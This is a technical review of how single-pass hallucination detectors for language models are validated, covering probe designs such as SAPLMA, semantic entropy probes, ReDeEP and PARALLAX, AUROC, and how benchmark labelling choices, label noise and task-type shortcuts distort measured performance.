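# Validating hallucination detectors for deployed language models: benchmark agreement and performance under distribution shift

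## How single-pass detectors work and how they are tested

In research on large language models, a hallucination is an answer that contains fabricated content. Some researchers use the word for false content, and others use it for content that a document supplied with the question does not support, even if it is true. A hallucination detector is a program that scores each answer, with higher scores for answers that are more likely to be hallucinated.

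A single-pass detector scores an answer using only numbers the model produced while writing it. Many other detectors look up the answer's claims, have a second model judge it, or put the same question to the model several times and compare the replies. Researchers usually validate single-pass detectors on a benchmark, a fixed test set of answers labelled "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". Agreement between scores and labels is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

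### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list that a layer outputs for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta that appears throughout this literature, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is 4,096 numbers long.

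Each layer adds two contributions to the hidden state. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, each head weighting some more than others. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's state separately; interpretability researchers have located much of a model's stored knowledge in these networks. Researchers call the running sum of these contributions the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to select the next token.

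A forward pass is one trip through the model's stack of layers. Each new token joins the input for the next, so the model needs one forward pass for each token it generates. "Single-pass" is therefore a loose term for running the model once to produce one answer.

Such a run produces a lot of data. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) stored the hidden states of Llama-2-7B for up to 96 tokens per answer, which took about 25 megabytes per answer. The designs below differ mainly in which parts of this data they use and what they learn to predict from it.

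### What the approach saves and what it requires

The first advantage of single-pass detectors is that they need little extra computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that methods that sample several answers typically draw five to ten, which multiplies the computation by the same factor. A detector that reuses existing hidden states adds very little. Salehmohamed and colleagues measured 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds to score a single answer, compared with about 4.3 seconds to generate and score it. The saving varies with the detector's design and the model, and some probes on a 70-billion-parameter model take about a second.

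The second advantage is that a deployed detector runs on the hidden states alone. Researchers need reference answers, search tools and judge models only to prepare the training labels. The detector can also give early warnings, because the model computes the hidden state that determines a token before it produces the token.

Single-pass detectors of the kind discussed here need access to the model's internals. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, sort detectors into black-box methods, which use only text, grey-box methods, which use measures of uncertainty such as token probabilities, and white-box methods, which use internal representations. The single-pass detectors here are white-box, so a customer or auditor who reaches a model through an interface that returns only text cannot run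 one on that model.

Auditors who can't access the hidden states of the model that wrote an answer can sometimes use those of another model they choose. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, fed answers written by one model through another and applied a detector to the second model's hidden states. This worked on trivia questions, and the largest detecting model usually did best, whichever model had written the answer.

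### The logistic probe

Most single-pass detectors contain a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states while the language model itself stays unchanged. The simplest is the logistic probe. For a hidden state h it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h is the sum of each entry times its weight, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the answer is hallucinated.

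For an invented hidden state of three numbers, h = (0.5, 0.2, 1.0), with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.3, the total is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0, so p = σ(1.0), or about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p for an answer labelled "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) for one labelled "not hallucinated". With p = 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 for the first label and 1.31 for the second. For Llama-2-7B, the whole probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers. The formula has no term for truth or sources, so the probe learns whatever distinction the labels encode.

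### SAPLMA: one layer, true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. In this work, hallucination means falsehood. They compiled 6,084 short sentences on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and companies. For five of the topics, they made false sentences by taking a fact from a table and substituting a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They fed each sentence to a model and recorded the hidden state of its last token at one layer.

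The classifier on top is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which makes it a little more elaborate than a logistic probe. It outputs the probability that the sentence is true, so detecting falsehoods means reversing the scale. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, rotating which topic was held out. At the best of the five language-model layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama-2-7B, compared with about 50% for guessing.

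Those sentences were all supplied answers, meaning text written in advance and fed to the model (papers say "teacher-forced"). A deployed detector judges text that the model generated itself, and Azaria and Mitchell also ran a smaller test on such text. Three people checked 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b against the web, and the classifier's AUROC on them ranged from 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the layer. The best layer changed from the 20th to the 28th, and Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the change.

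### Semantic entropy probes: predicting disagreement

The semantic entropy probe of Kossen and colleagues has a different training target. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. To compute it, one samples ten answers and groups those that mean the same, which a second language model decides by testing whether each answer implies the other. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the entropy is

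H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

H is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning, about 0.90 when they split six, three and one among three meanings, and 2.30 when each has a different meaning.

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues stored a hidden state from one ordinary answer, sampled ten more answers, and computed the entropy. They then split the questions into "high" and "low" groups at the cut-off that made each group as uniform as possible, and fitted a logistic probe to predict a question's group from its hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The trained probe takes a single hidden state, either from the end of the answer or from the last token of the question, which is available before the model has written anything.

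Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe follows the model's uncertainty by adding to each trivia question a passage that contained the answer. With the passages, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its actual entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

Uncertainty is only a stand-in for error, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of zero. Kossen and colleagues therefore reported two sets of AUROC values. The first measured how well the probes distinguished high from low entropy, and ranged from 0.7 to 0.95. The second measured how well the probes predicted whether answers were correct, which is the test of hallucination detection if hallucination means a wrong answer. On this second test, the probes came on average within 0.03 of probes trained directly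 on correctness when both were tested on familiar datasets, while the sampling methods, which need far more compute, did better than either.

### ReDeEP: the source against stored knowledge

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) addressed retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A hallucination here is a statement that the documents contradict or do not support. They hypothesized that such statements arise when the model relies too little on the documents and too much on the knowledge stored in its feed-forward networks. ReDeEP scores the model's reliance on each.

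The external context score compares the answer with the documents. For each answer token and attention head, the method takes the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention from that head and averages their last-layer hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's last-layer hidden state, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A low score means the answer has moved away from the text the head attended to.

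The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. The method converts the hidden state into a probability distribution over the vocabulary just before and just after the network acts. It then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical.

For each token t the detector combines the two:

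score(t) = α · Σ P(t) − β · Σ E(t),

where P is the knowledge score, summed over selected later layers, E is the context score, summed over selected heads, and α and β are positive. The average over all tokens is the score of the answer. A second version compares longer chunks of text with a separate embedding model, so part of its signal comes from outside the original run.

The evidence for the mechanism comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people annotated for content the documents do not support. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score on faithful answers than on hallucinated ones. When Sun and colleagues disturbed the selected heads and feed-forward networks, the model's fit to faithful answers changed more than when they disturbed others. That supports a causal role for these components in producing faithful text. For Llama-2-7B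 on RAGTruth, the combined score was moderately good at separating individual faithful answers from hallucinated ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 for the token version and 0.75 for the chunk version.

ReDeEP needs labelled data, though less obviously than a probe does. Sun and colleagues used RAGTruth's training set to identify the relevant heads and layers, and they describe α and β as regression coefficients. Dubanowska and colleagues class the method as unsupervised but add that its settings need tuning for each dataset.

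### The PARALLAX probe: changes between layers

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods and adds a new probe called DRIFT. Another detector has the same name, so "PARALLAX probe" is less ambiguous. The probe is based on the idea that the change in a hidden state from one layer to the next may be more informative than the state at any single layer.

The method runs the question and answer through the model, collects hidden states at 60, 70, 80 and 85% of the model's depth, and averages them over all answer tokens at each layer. For each of the six pairs of layers, it records the difference between the two averages, the length of that difference, and the cosine similarity of the averages. With Llama-3.3-70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers, this comes to 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 numbers per answer. A logistic probe then learns to predict the benchmark's hallucination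 labels from these numbers. The method therefore requires labels. One sentence in the paper lists it among those that need none, but the abstract, the cost table and an appendix all treat it as supervised.

The differences between layers matter little, and the probe's performance seems to come mostly from the choice of upper layers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested a variant that concatenates the averaged states from three of the layers and computes no differences. Across twelve models, its mean AUROC on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains, was 0.883, against 0.879 for the full probe. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the variant scored 0.718 and the full probe 0.669.

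A detector in such comparisons may differ from the original method of the same name. The "SAPLMA" that Hussain and Kantarcioglu test in *PARALLAX* is a logistic regression fitted to each benchmark's labels, whereas the original is a deeper network trained on true and false sentences. Their version of the semantic entropy probe uses a small neural network instead of Kossen and colleagues' logistic regression, and their main results omit ReDeEP. Their figures for "SAPLMA" are therefore good evidence about simple supervised probes but only indirect evidence about the original 2023 detector.

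### The validation recipe

Despite these differences, researchers test the detectors in much the same way. Mrykhin and Malykh, for example, had Qwen3 models briefly answer questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. A program labelled each answer by checking whether it contained the reference answer. The researchers fitted logistic probes on 10,000 training questions, chose the best layer on 1,000 validation questions, and computed AUROC on 17,944 test questions. The AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.762.

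Each step can vary. The answers may come from the model under test, as here, or be supplied, as in four of the six test sets in *PARALLAX*. The label may come from a matching rule, a human annotator or another language model, and its source affects what it measures. Salehmohamed and colleagues, for instance, trained mainly on labels from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which judged whether a given passage supported each answer.

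Studies also differ in how they split data between training and testing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 80% of each test set for training and 20% for testing, with the same proportion of hallucinated answers in both parts. This keeps the test answers out of training, but they are still of the same kind and from the same source as the training answers. Azaria and Mitchell held out each topic in turn, which is a stricter test because the classifier is not trained on any sentences about the test topic.

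### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

To turn a detector's scores into alarms, someone must set an operating threshold, the score above which the system flags an answer. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the system flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it does not flag. The example below shows the calculation for ten hypothetical answers, four of them hallucinated, at a threshold of 0.60.

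| Answer | Score | Benchmark label | Alarm at 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | hallucinated | yes |
| B | 0.81 | hallucinated | yes |
| C | 0.70 | sound | yes |
| D | 0.64 | hallucinated | yes |
| E | 0.52 | sound | no |
| F | 0.41 | sound | no |
| G | 0.38 | sound | no |
| H | 0.35 | hallucinated | no |
| I | 0.22 | sound | no |
| J | 0.10 | sound | no |

The system flags three of the four hallucinated answers, so sensitivity is 75%. It passes five of the six sound answers, so specificity is 83%. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.30, the system also flags H and sensitivity rises to 100%, but it then flags four of the six sound answers (C, E, F and G), and specificity drops to 33%.

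AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one hallucinated answer and one sound one, in which the hallucinated answer has the higher score. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six sound answers, D outscores all but C, and H outscores only I and J. The total is 19 of 24, an AUROC of 0.79. (A tie would count as half.) The name refers to the equivalent definition, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

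AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a good AUROC even if its threshold is badly placed. On sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, SAPLMA's classifier at the 28th layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at the default threshold of 0.5, because it rated too many sentences as true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, accuracy on the rest was 71%.

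The figure a prospective user is most likely to see is a published AUROC, such as the 0.915 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu report for their probe on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B. This measures agreement with the labels on one collection of answers. It does not by itself show that the detector will catch fabrications in unlabelled answers to new questions from users. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors, including SAPLMA and ReDeEP, on one dataset and tested them on another, most scored close to chance.

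## What the benchmark labels measure

The meaning of a published AUROC depends on how the benchmark labels were produced. Comparing a model's answer with a short reference answer can test either whether the reference supports everything in the model's answer or whether everything in the model's answer is true. These tests can give the same answer different labels.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

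An answer is faithful if the given source or reference answer supports every claim in it. It is factually correct if none of its claims is false, whether or not the reference mentions them. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express the two criteria as formulas. For an answer a and a set of reference answers R, they amount to:

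y_faith(a, R) = 1[a contains a claim c that R does not support]

y_fact(a, R) = 1[a contains a claim c that R contradicts, or that is specific and false]

The bracket equals 1 ("hallucinated") when the statement inside it is true, and 0 otherwise. A specific claim is one a person can check, such as a date, name or number. A reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. For instance, the reference "Paris" neither supports nor contradicts the claim that Paris lies on the Seine.

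The table applies both formulas to the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference.

| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | 1 | 0 |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |

The labels differ only for the answer about the Seine. That answer makes two claims, and the reference supports the first but does not address the second, so y_faith is 1. The second claim is true and nothing in the reference contradicts it, so y_fact is 0. A detector that gives this answer a low score is therefore wrong under y_faith but right under y_fact.

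Some labelling rules match neither formula. Mrykhin and Malykh's rule checks only whether an answer contains the reference, so if the reference is "Paris", it labels "Paris, founded in 1887" as not hallucinated, although both formulas mark that answer as hallucinated.

The right criterion depends on the use. When software supplies documents along with the question, the operator may want every statement in the answer to be traceable to them, which makes faithfulness the natural target. The reference answer to a trivia question is often a single name or date, and it isn't meant to list everything true that an answer could add. Valjakka and colleagues criticize only benchmarks of this second kind, where the goal is factual correctness but the labels test faithfulness.

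### Automatic labels compared with human ones

Such a mismatch is common. Valjakka and colleagues examined how five earlier papers on hallucination detectors labelled short answers. Four used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference, with cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.5, and some of the four added other similarity measures. The fifth used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer meant the same as the expected one. None of these rules explicitly requires evidence beyond the reference.

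To measure the effect, they drew 300 questions in about equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 question-answer pairs. One annotator labelled all 900 for factual correctness, checking the reference first and then outside sources if the reference did not settle a claim. The annotator labelled 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as sound.

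A second annotator labelled 300 of the pairs independently and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here chance agreement was about 50%, and kappa was 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879).

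ROUGE-L agreed much less with the human labels, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.47 depending on which model had written the answers. Valjakka and colleagues chose its cut-off on two thirds of the human-labelled answers and applied it to the remaining third, repeating this for each third. At these cut-offs, ROUGE-L missed 195 of the 401 hallucinated answers and wrongly marked 63 of the 499 sound ones as hallucinated. The best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 to 0.5 used in the earlier papers, because a long correct answer shares only a small fraction of its words with a short reference.

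An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, made the opposite error. Valjakka and colleagues used it to test whether each answer followed from the reference. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, it marked 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinated, and kappa was at most 0.053. This is close to applying the faithfulness formula literally, since almost any full sentence contains more information than a one-word reference. Kappa rose only to between 0.22 and 0.40 with the cut-off that best fitted the human labels.

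The seven language-model judges each labelled the answers under several prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination was any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and the judges were told not to use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, a claim's absence from the reference did not count as contradiction, and extra details were hallucinations only if they were false. In the table, kappa is the average over the three answering models, and the error counts cover all 900 answers.

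| Judge | κ, faithfulness prompt | Sound answers marked / hallucinations missed | κ, factual prompt | Sound answers marked / hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 381 / 4 | 0.72 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 255 / 15 | 0.72 | 58 / 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 172 / 50 | 0.65 | 65 / 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 84 / 43 | 0.74 | 54 / 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 181 / 61 | 0.57 | 51 / 136 |
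| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 278 / 48 | 0.51 | 95 / 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 216 / 108 | 0.33 | 26 / 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, all seven judges marked too many sound answers as hallucinations, and the factual prompt reduced this error for every judge. The two most capable judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, produced very different labels from the same faithfulness prompt, so a more capable judge does not necessarily apply the intended criterion. Llama-3-8B is the main exception to the general improvement. With the factual prompt, it missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations, although it had correctly labelled all six simple test cases of the rule.

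The factual prompt was also longer and set out its rules as a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short factual prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt, and ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini. The faithfulness prompts reached a kappa of 0.41 in the short format and 0.31 in the structured format, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the factual prompts. Changing only the criterion altered about 30% of the labels in the short format and 34% in the structured one, while changing only the format of the factual prompt altered 4%. The change of criterion also allowed the judge to use outside knowledge, which it needs to check details missing from the reference.

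A further experiment tested whether true extra details were causing the detector to mark sound answers as hallucinated. GPT-5.6 Sol took answers that both annotators had labelled sound and deleted everything except the core answer. For the 138 answers where this worked, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt marked 73 of the full answers as hallucinated, but only 32 of the shortened ones. The extra details therefore account for more than half of these errors.

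These cases count as errors only when the standard is factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so the study cannot show how well the judges applied the criterion in the first prompt. The study also relies on one person's labels for most answers. A length limit cut off 258 of the answers mid-text.

### ROUGE labels and answer length

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues examined how the choice of labels affects detector scores. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from NQ-Open (real Google queries), TriviaQA and SQuAD, and labelled every answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They then computed the AUROC of six detectors against each set of labels.

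Perplexity, a score based on how low a probability the model gave to the words of its answer, dropped the most. For Mistral on NQ-Open, its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop, which is the difference divided by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure gives 31%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance. Most detectors lost less, and some gained. Semantic entropy, for example, rose from 0.769 to 0.832 for Llama on TriviaQA.

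Much of the discrepancy comes from answer length. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the answer's words in that sequence and the share of the reference's words in it. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is

2 × (1/n) × 1 / (1/n + 1) = 2 / (n + 1).

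An answer that contains a one-word reference scores 0.33 if it is five words long and 0.29 if it is six. With a cut-off of 0.3 and a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words therefore counts as hallucinated, even if it is correct. In one example from the paper, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model's answer gives the author and the correct date in twelve words, so it scores 0.15 against the reference "1813". The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

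Answer length alone therefore predicted the ROUGE labels very well. For Mistral on NQ-Open, its AUROC was 0.934, higher than that of any of the six detectors. With the judge's labels, it was 0.634. Janiak and colleagues also found that some detectors' scores correlate strongly with length. For Mistral's answers, the correlation was 0.89 for Eigenscore, which measures how consistent the internal representations of several sampled answers are, and 0.80 for eRank, which measures how spread out the hidden states are. When the judge's labels replaced the ROUGE labels, Eigenscore's AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.669 and eRank's from 0.925 to 0.678.

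Only part of length's apparent ability to detect incorrect answers is an artefact of ROUGE. When the prompt included five example answers, length had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral against the judge's labels, because incorrect answers tended to be longer. Perplexity scored 0.78 for Llama and 0.64 for Mistral in the same setting. The examples also made the ROUGE labels and the judge's labels agree more closely, probably because they led the models to write short answers in the style of the references.

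The judge's labels are also imperfect. Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, and they agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE's. But Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so neither percentage is an estimate for ordinary answers, and the sample reveals little about errors that both make. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also supports using a language model as the judge. It tested six groups of hallucination metrics on the output of 37 language models, and found that the metrics often disagreed with human judgments and that evaluation with GPT-4 gave the best results overall.

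Labels also differ for refusals. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, but under the factual-correctness formula an answer such as "I am not sure" is sound because it makes no factual claim. In one setting Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions, so whether refusals count as hallucinations determines the label of 22% of the answers.

None of the six detectors is a trained probe. A probe fitted to ROUGE labels could be affected more strongly, since training would reward it for using answer length as a shortcut.

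### How label errors change measured performance

Labels can be wrong even when they target the right criterion. In the simplest case, the labeller's errors are independent of the detector's. That is, the detector flags the same share of truly hallucinated answers whether or not the labeller labelled them correctly, and likewise for truly sound answers.

Suppose 30% of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and a detector has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.90. The labeller mislabels 10% of the hallucinated answers and 10% of the sound ones.

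| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled sound |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hallucinated (300) | 270, of which 216 flagged | 30, of which 24 flagged |
| Truly sound (700) | 70, of which 7 flagged | 630, of which 63 flagged |

An evaluator who has only the labels sees 340 answers marked as hallucinated, of which the detector flags 216 + 7 = 223, so measured sensitivity is 223/340, or about 0.66. The detector leaves 573 of the 660 answers labelled sound unflagged, so measured specificity is about 0.87. Both figures are too low. Sensitivity is affected more because 70 of the 340 answers labelled hallucinated are actually sound, and the detector correctly leaves most of them unflagged.

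A perfect detector would also look flawed. It would flag 270 of the 340 answers labelled hallucinated, for a measured sensitivity of 0.79.

The distortion grows when hallucinations are rare. If only 5% of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the same labeller labels 45 of the 50 hallucinated answers and 95 of the 950 sound ones as hallucinated. The detector flags 36 of the 45 and about 10 of the 95, so its measured sensitivity is about 0.33 (46 of 140), although its true sensitivity is still 0.80.

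Mismatched criteria have a similar effect, but the errors are mostly in one direction. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt marked 641 answers as hallucinated, but only 386 of these contained a factual error according to the human labels. A detector that matched the human labels perfectly would flag only those 386 of the 641, so its sensitivity measured against GPT-5-mini's labels would be 0.60.

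### Detectors that share the labeller's errors

Independent errors usually make a good detector look worse than it is, but errors that a detector shares with the labeller can make it look better. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose a second detector flags exactly the answers that the labeller marks as hallucinated. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 1.00. Their true values are both 0.90, the same as the labeller's, and the detector misclassifies 100 of the 1,000 answers.

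A detector that makes half as many mistakes as the copying detector could still score clearly worse. If its true sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95 and its errors were independent of the labeller's, its measured sensitivity would be 0.76 and its measured specificity 0.91.

An experiment by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, came close to this case. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied documents, and a hallucination is a statement that the documents contradict or do not mention. Single annotators were only about 77% accurate on this task, so Chen and colleagues collected several labels for each answer, up to six, and combined them by vote. They then made four sets of worse labels:

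- **Language-model labels.** A commercial model judged each answer. Its labels were 74.9% accurate.
- **Dissenting workers.** Wherever a randomly chosen annotator had disagreed with the final label, that annotator's label replaced it.
- **Dissenting labels.** Individual labels that disagreed with the final ones replaced them at random.
- **Random flips.** A random 15% of the final labels changed to the opposite.

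The two sets based on dissent also had about 15% noise. The next table gives each detector's accuracy, the share of answers on which it matched the labels. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other sampled answers. The plain judge is a prompted language model. The next two detectors are versions of it, one with three worked examples in the prompt and one with an automatically improved prompt. The last is a smaller model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on human-verified labels.

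| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Plain judge | Judge with examples | Judge with improved prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-verified | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.718 | 0.727 |
| Language-model labels | 0.747 | not given | 0.930 | 0.913 | 0.685 |
| Dissenting workers | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| Dissenting labels | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.684 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Random flips | 0.578 | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.605 |

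When scored against language-model labels, the two modified judges appeared to be more than 90% accurate, although their true accuracy was below 75%. Their prompts were developed from the prompt that produced the labels, so the judges tended to make the same mistakes as the labelling model. The other two detectors showed no such gain in accuracy, but their F1 scores rose from 0.675 to 0.763 for SelfCheckGPT and from 0.663 to 0.708 for the fine-tuned model. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and it tends to increase with the base rate. Part of the rise may therefore have occurred because the labelling model marked a larger share of answers as hallucinated.

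The random flips lowered accuracy by about as much as expected for independent errors. If 15% of labels change at random, a detector with true accuracy 0.749 should match 0.85 × 0.749 + 0.15 × 0.251 = 0.67 of them, and the plain judge matched 0.66. Labels from dissenting annotators lowered accuracy by one to seven percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree mainly on difficult answers, where the detectors are also unreliable, so a wrong label sometimes raises a detector's measured accuracy and sometimes lowers it.

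Label errors also matter in training. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the last detector on the noisy labels and tested it on the human-verified ones, its F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

These detectors all work on text, but probes on hidden states face the same risk. If researchers train a probe on one judge's labels and test it on more labels from that judge, the probe can learn any of the judge's errors that the hidden states help to predict, and those errors will be scored as correct. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained mainly on labels from Mistral-7B, so they would need labels from another source to rule this out.

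### Ranking detectors with imperfect labels

Imperfect labels can still show which of two detectors has the higher AUROC, even if the absolute figures are wrong, when the label errors are independent of the detectors' scores and the labels are better than chance.

Let α be the share of truly hallucinated answers among those labelled hallucinated, and β the share among those labelled sound. AUROC compares one answer from each group. The labels put the pair in the right order with probability α(1 − β) and in the reverse order with probability (1 − α)β. In all other pairs the two answers are both hallucinated or both sound, and each is equally likely to have the higher score. Combining these cases gives

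measured AUROC = 0.5 + (α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

The factor α − β depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every detector. In the example with 1,000 answers, α is 270/340 = 0.79 and β is 30/660 = 0.05, so the factor is about 0.75. True AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 are then measured as 0.76 and 0.69. The order is unchanged, but the gap is a quarter smaller, and detecting it with the same confidence would take roughly 1.8 times as many answers. An evaluator who knows α and β can recover the true AUROCs by reversing the formula.

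Sensitivity alone does not have this property. Suppose one detector has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and a second has 0.78 and 0.70. The second is worse on both measures, but with the same labels its measured sensitivity is 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the first. This is because it raises more false alarms, and some of them fall on sound answers that the labeller wrongly marked as hallucinations.

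Published rankings change with the labels. For Mistral on NQ-Open, Janiak and colleagues found that semantic entropy ranked fourth of six detectors with ROUGE labels, where eRank was best, but first with the judge's labels. On TRIVIA+, the judge with the improved prompt had the lowest accuracy of the five detectors on human-verified labels but beat both SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on language-model labels. When labels were flipped at random, the three judges kept their order, as the theory predicts for detectors that give fixed yes-or-no answers. SelfCheckGPT fell from first to last, probably because Chen and colleagues set its threshold to maximize F1, and the best threshold for F1 depends on the labels.

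Independence therefore needs to be checked. Valjakka and colleagues recommend comparing automatic labels with a small set of human labels that apply the intended criterion. Such a set can also show whether the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of answer. In their data, the errors were concentrated in longer answers. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A detector whose scores rise with answer length will give its highest scores to the answers whose labels are least reliable. The formula for independent errors can then fail for that detector, even with labels from the best judges in the study.

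## What else can produce a high benchmark score

Even if every benchmark label is correct, a detector can agree with the labels without detecting hallucination. A probe learns to use features of the hidden states that correlate with the label. Some are shortcuts, which predict the label in the test set but are not evidence that an answer is fabricated. Better labels remove the advantage that ROUGE gave to answer length, but they do not remove shortcuts that arise when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, uses answers written in advance, or has similar wording in all its sentences.

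### Task type

Sun and colleagues tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth, which combines three tasks. Models answer everyday questions from supplied passages, summarize news articles, or describe a business from structured data such as its address, facilities and customer reviews, a task called data-to-text writing. Hallucination here means content that the supplied material does not support. Models make the most mistakes in data-to-text writing. In the test set, annotators found hallucinations in 82% of Llama-2-7B's business descriptions, compared with 35% of its answers and 34% of its summaries.

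Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags all data-to-text answers, and only those, without using the answer's text. For Llama-2-7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712. The published AUROCs on the same test set are 0.733 for the token version of ReDeEP, 0.714 for the semantic entropy probe and 0.704 for SAPLMA.

The three tasks have 150 test answers each, of which 123, 52 and 51 are hallucinated. The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers, for a sensitivity of 0.544, and 27 of the 224 sound ones, for a specificity of 0.879. For a detector with only yes-or-no outputs, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.712.

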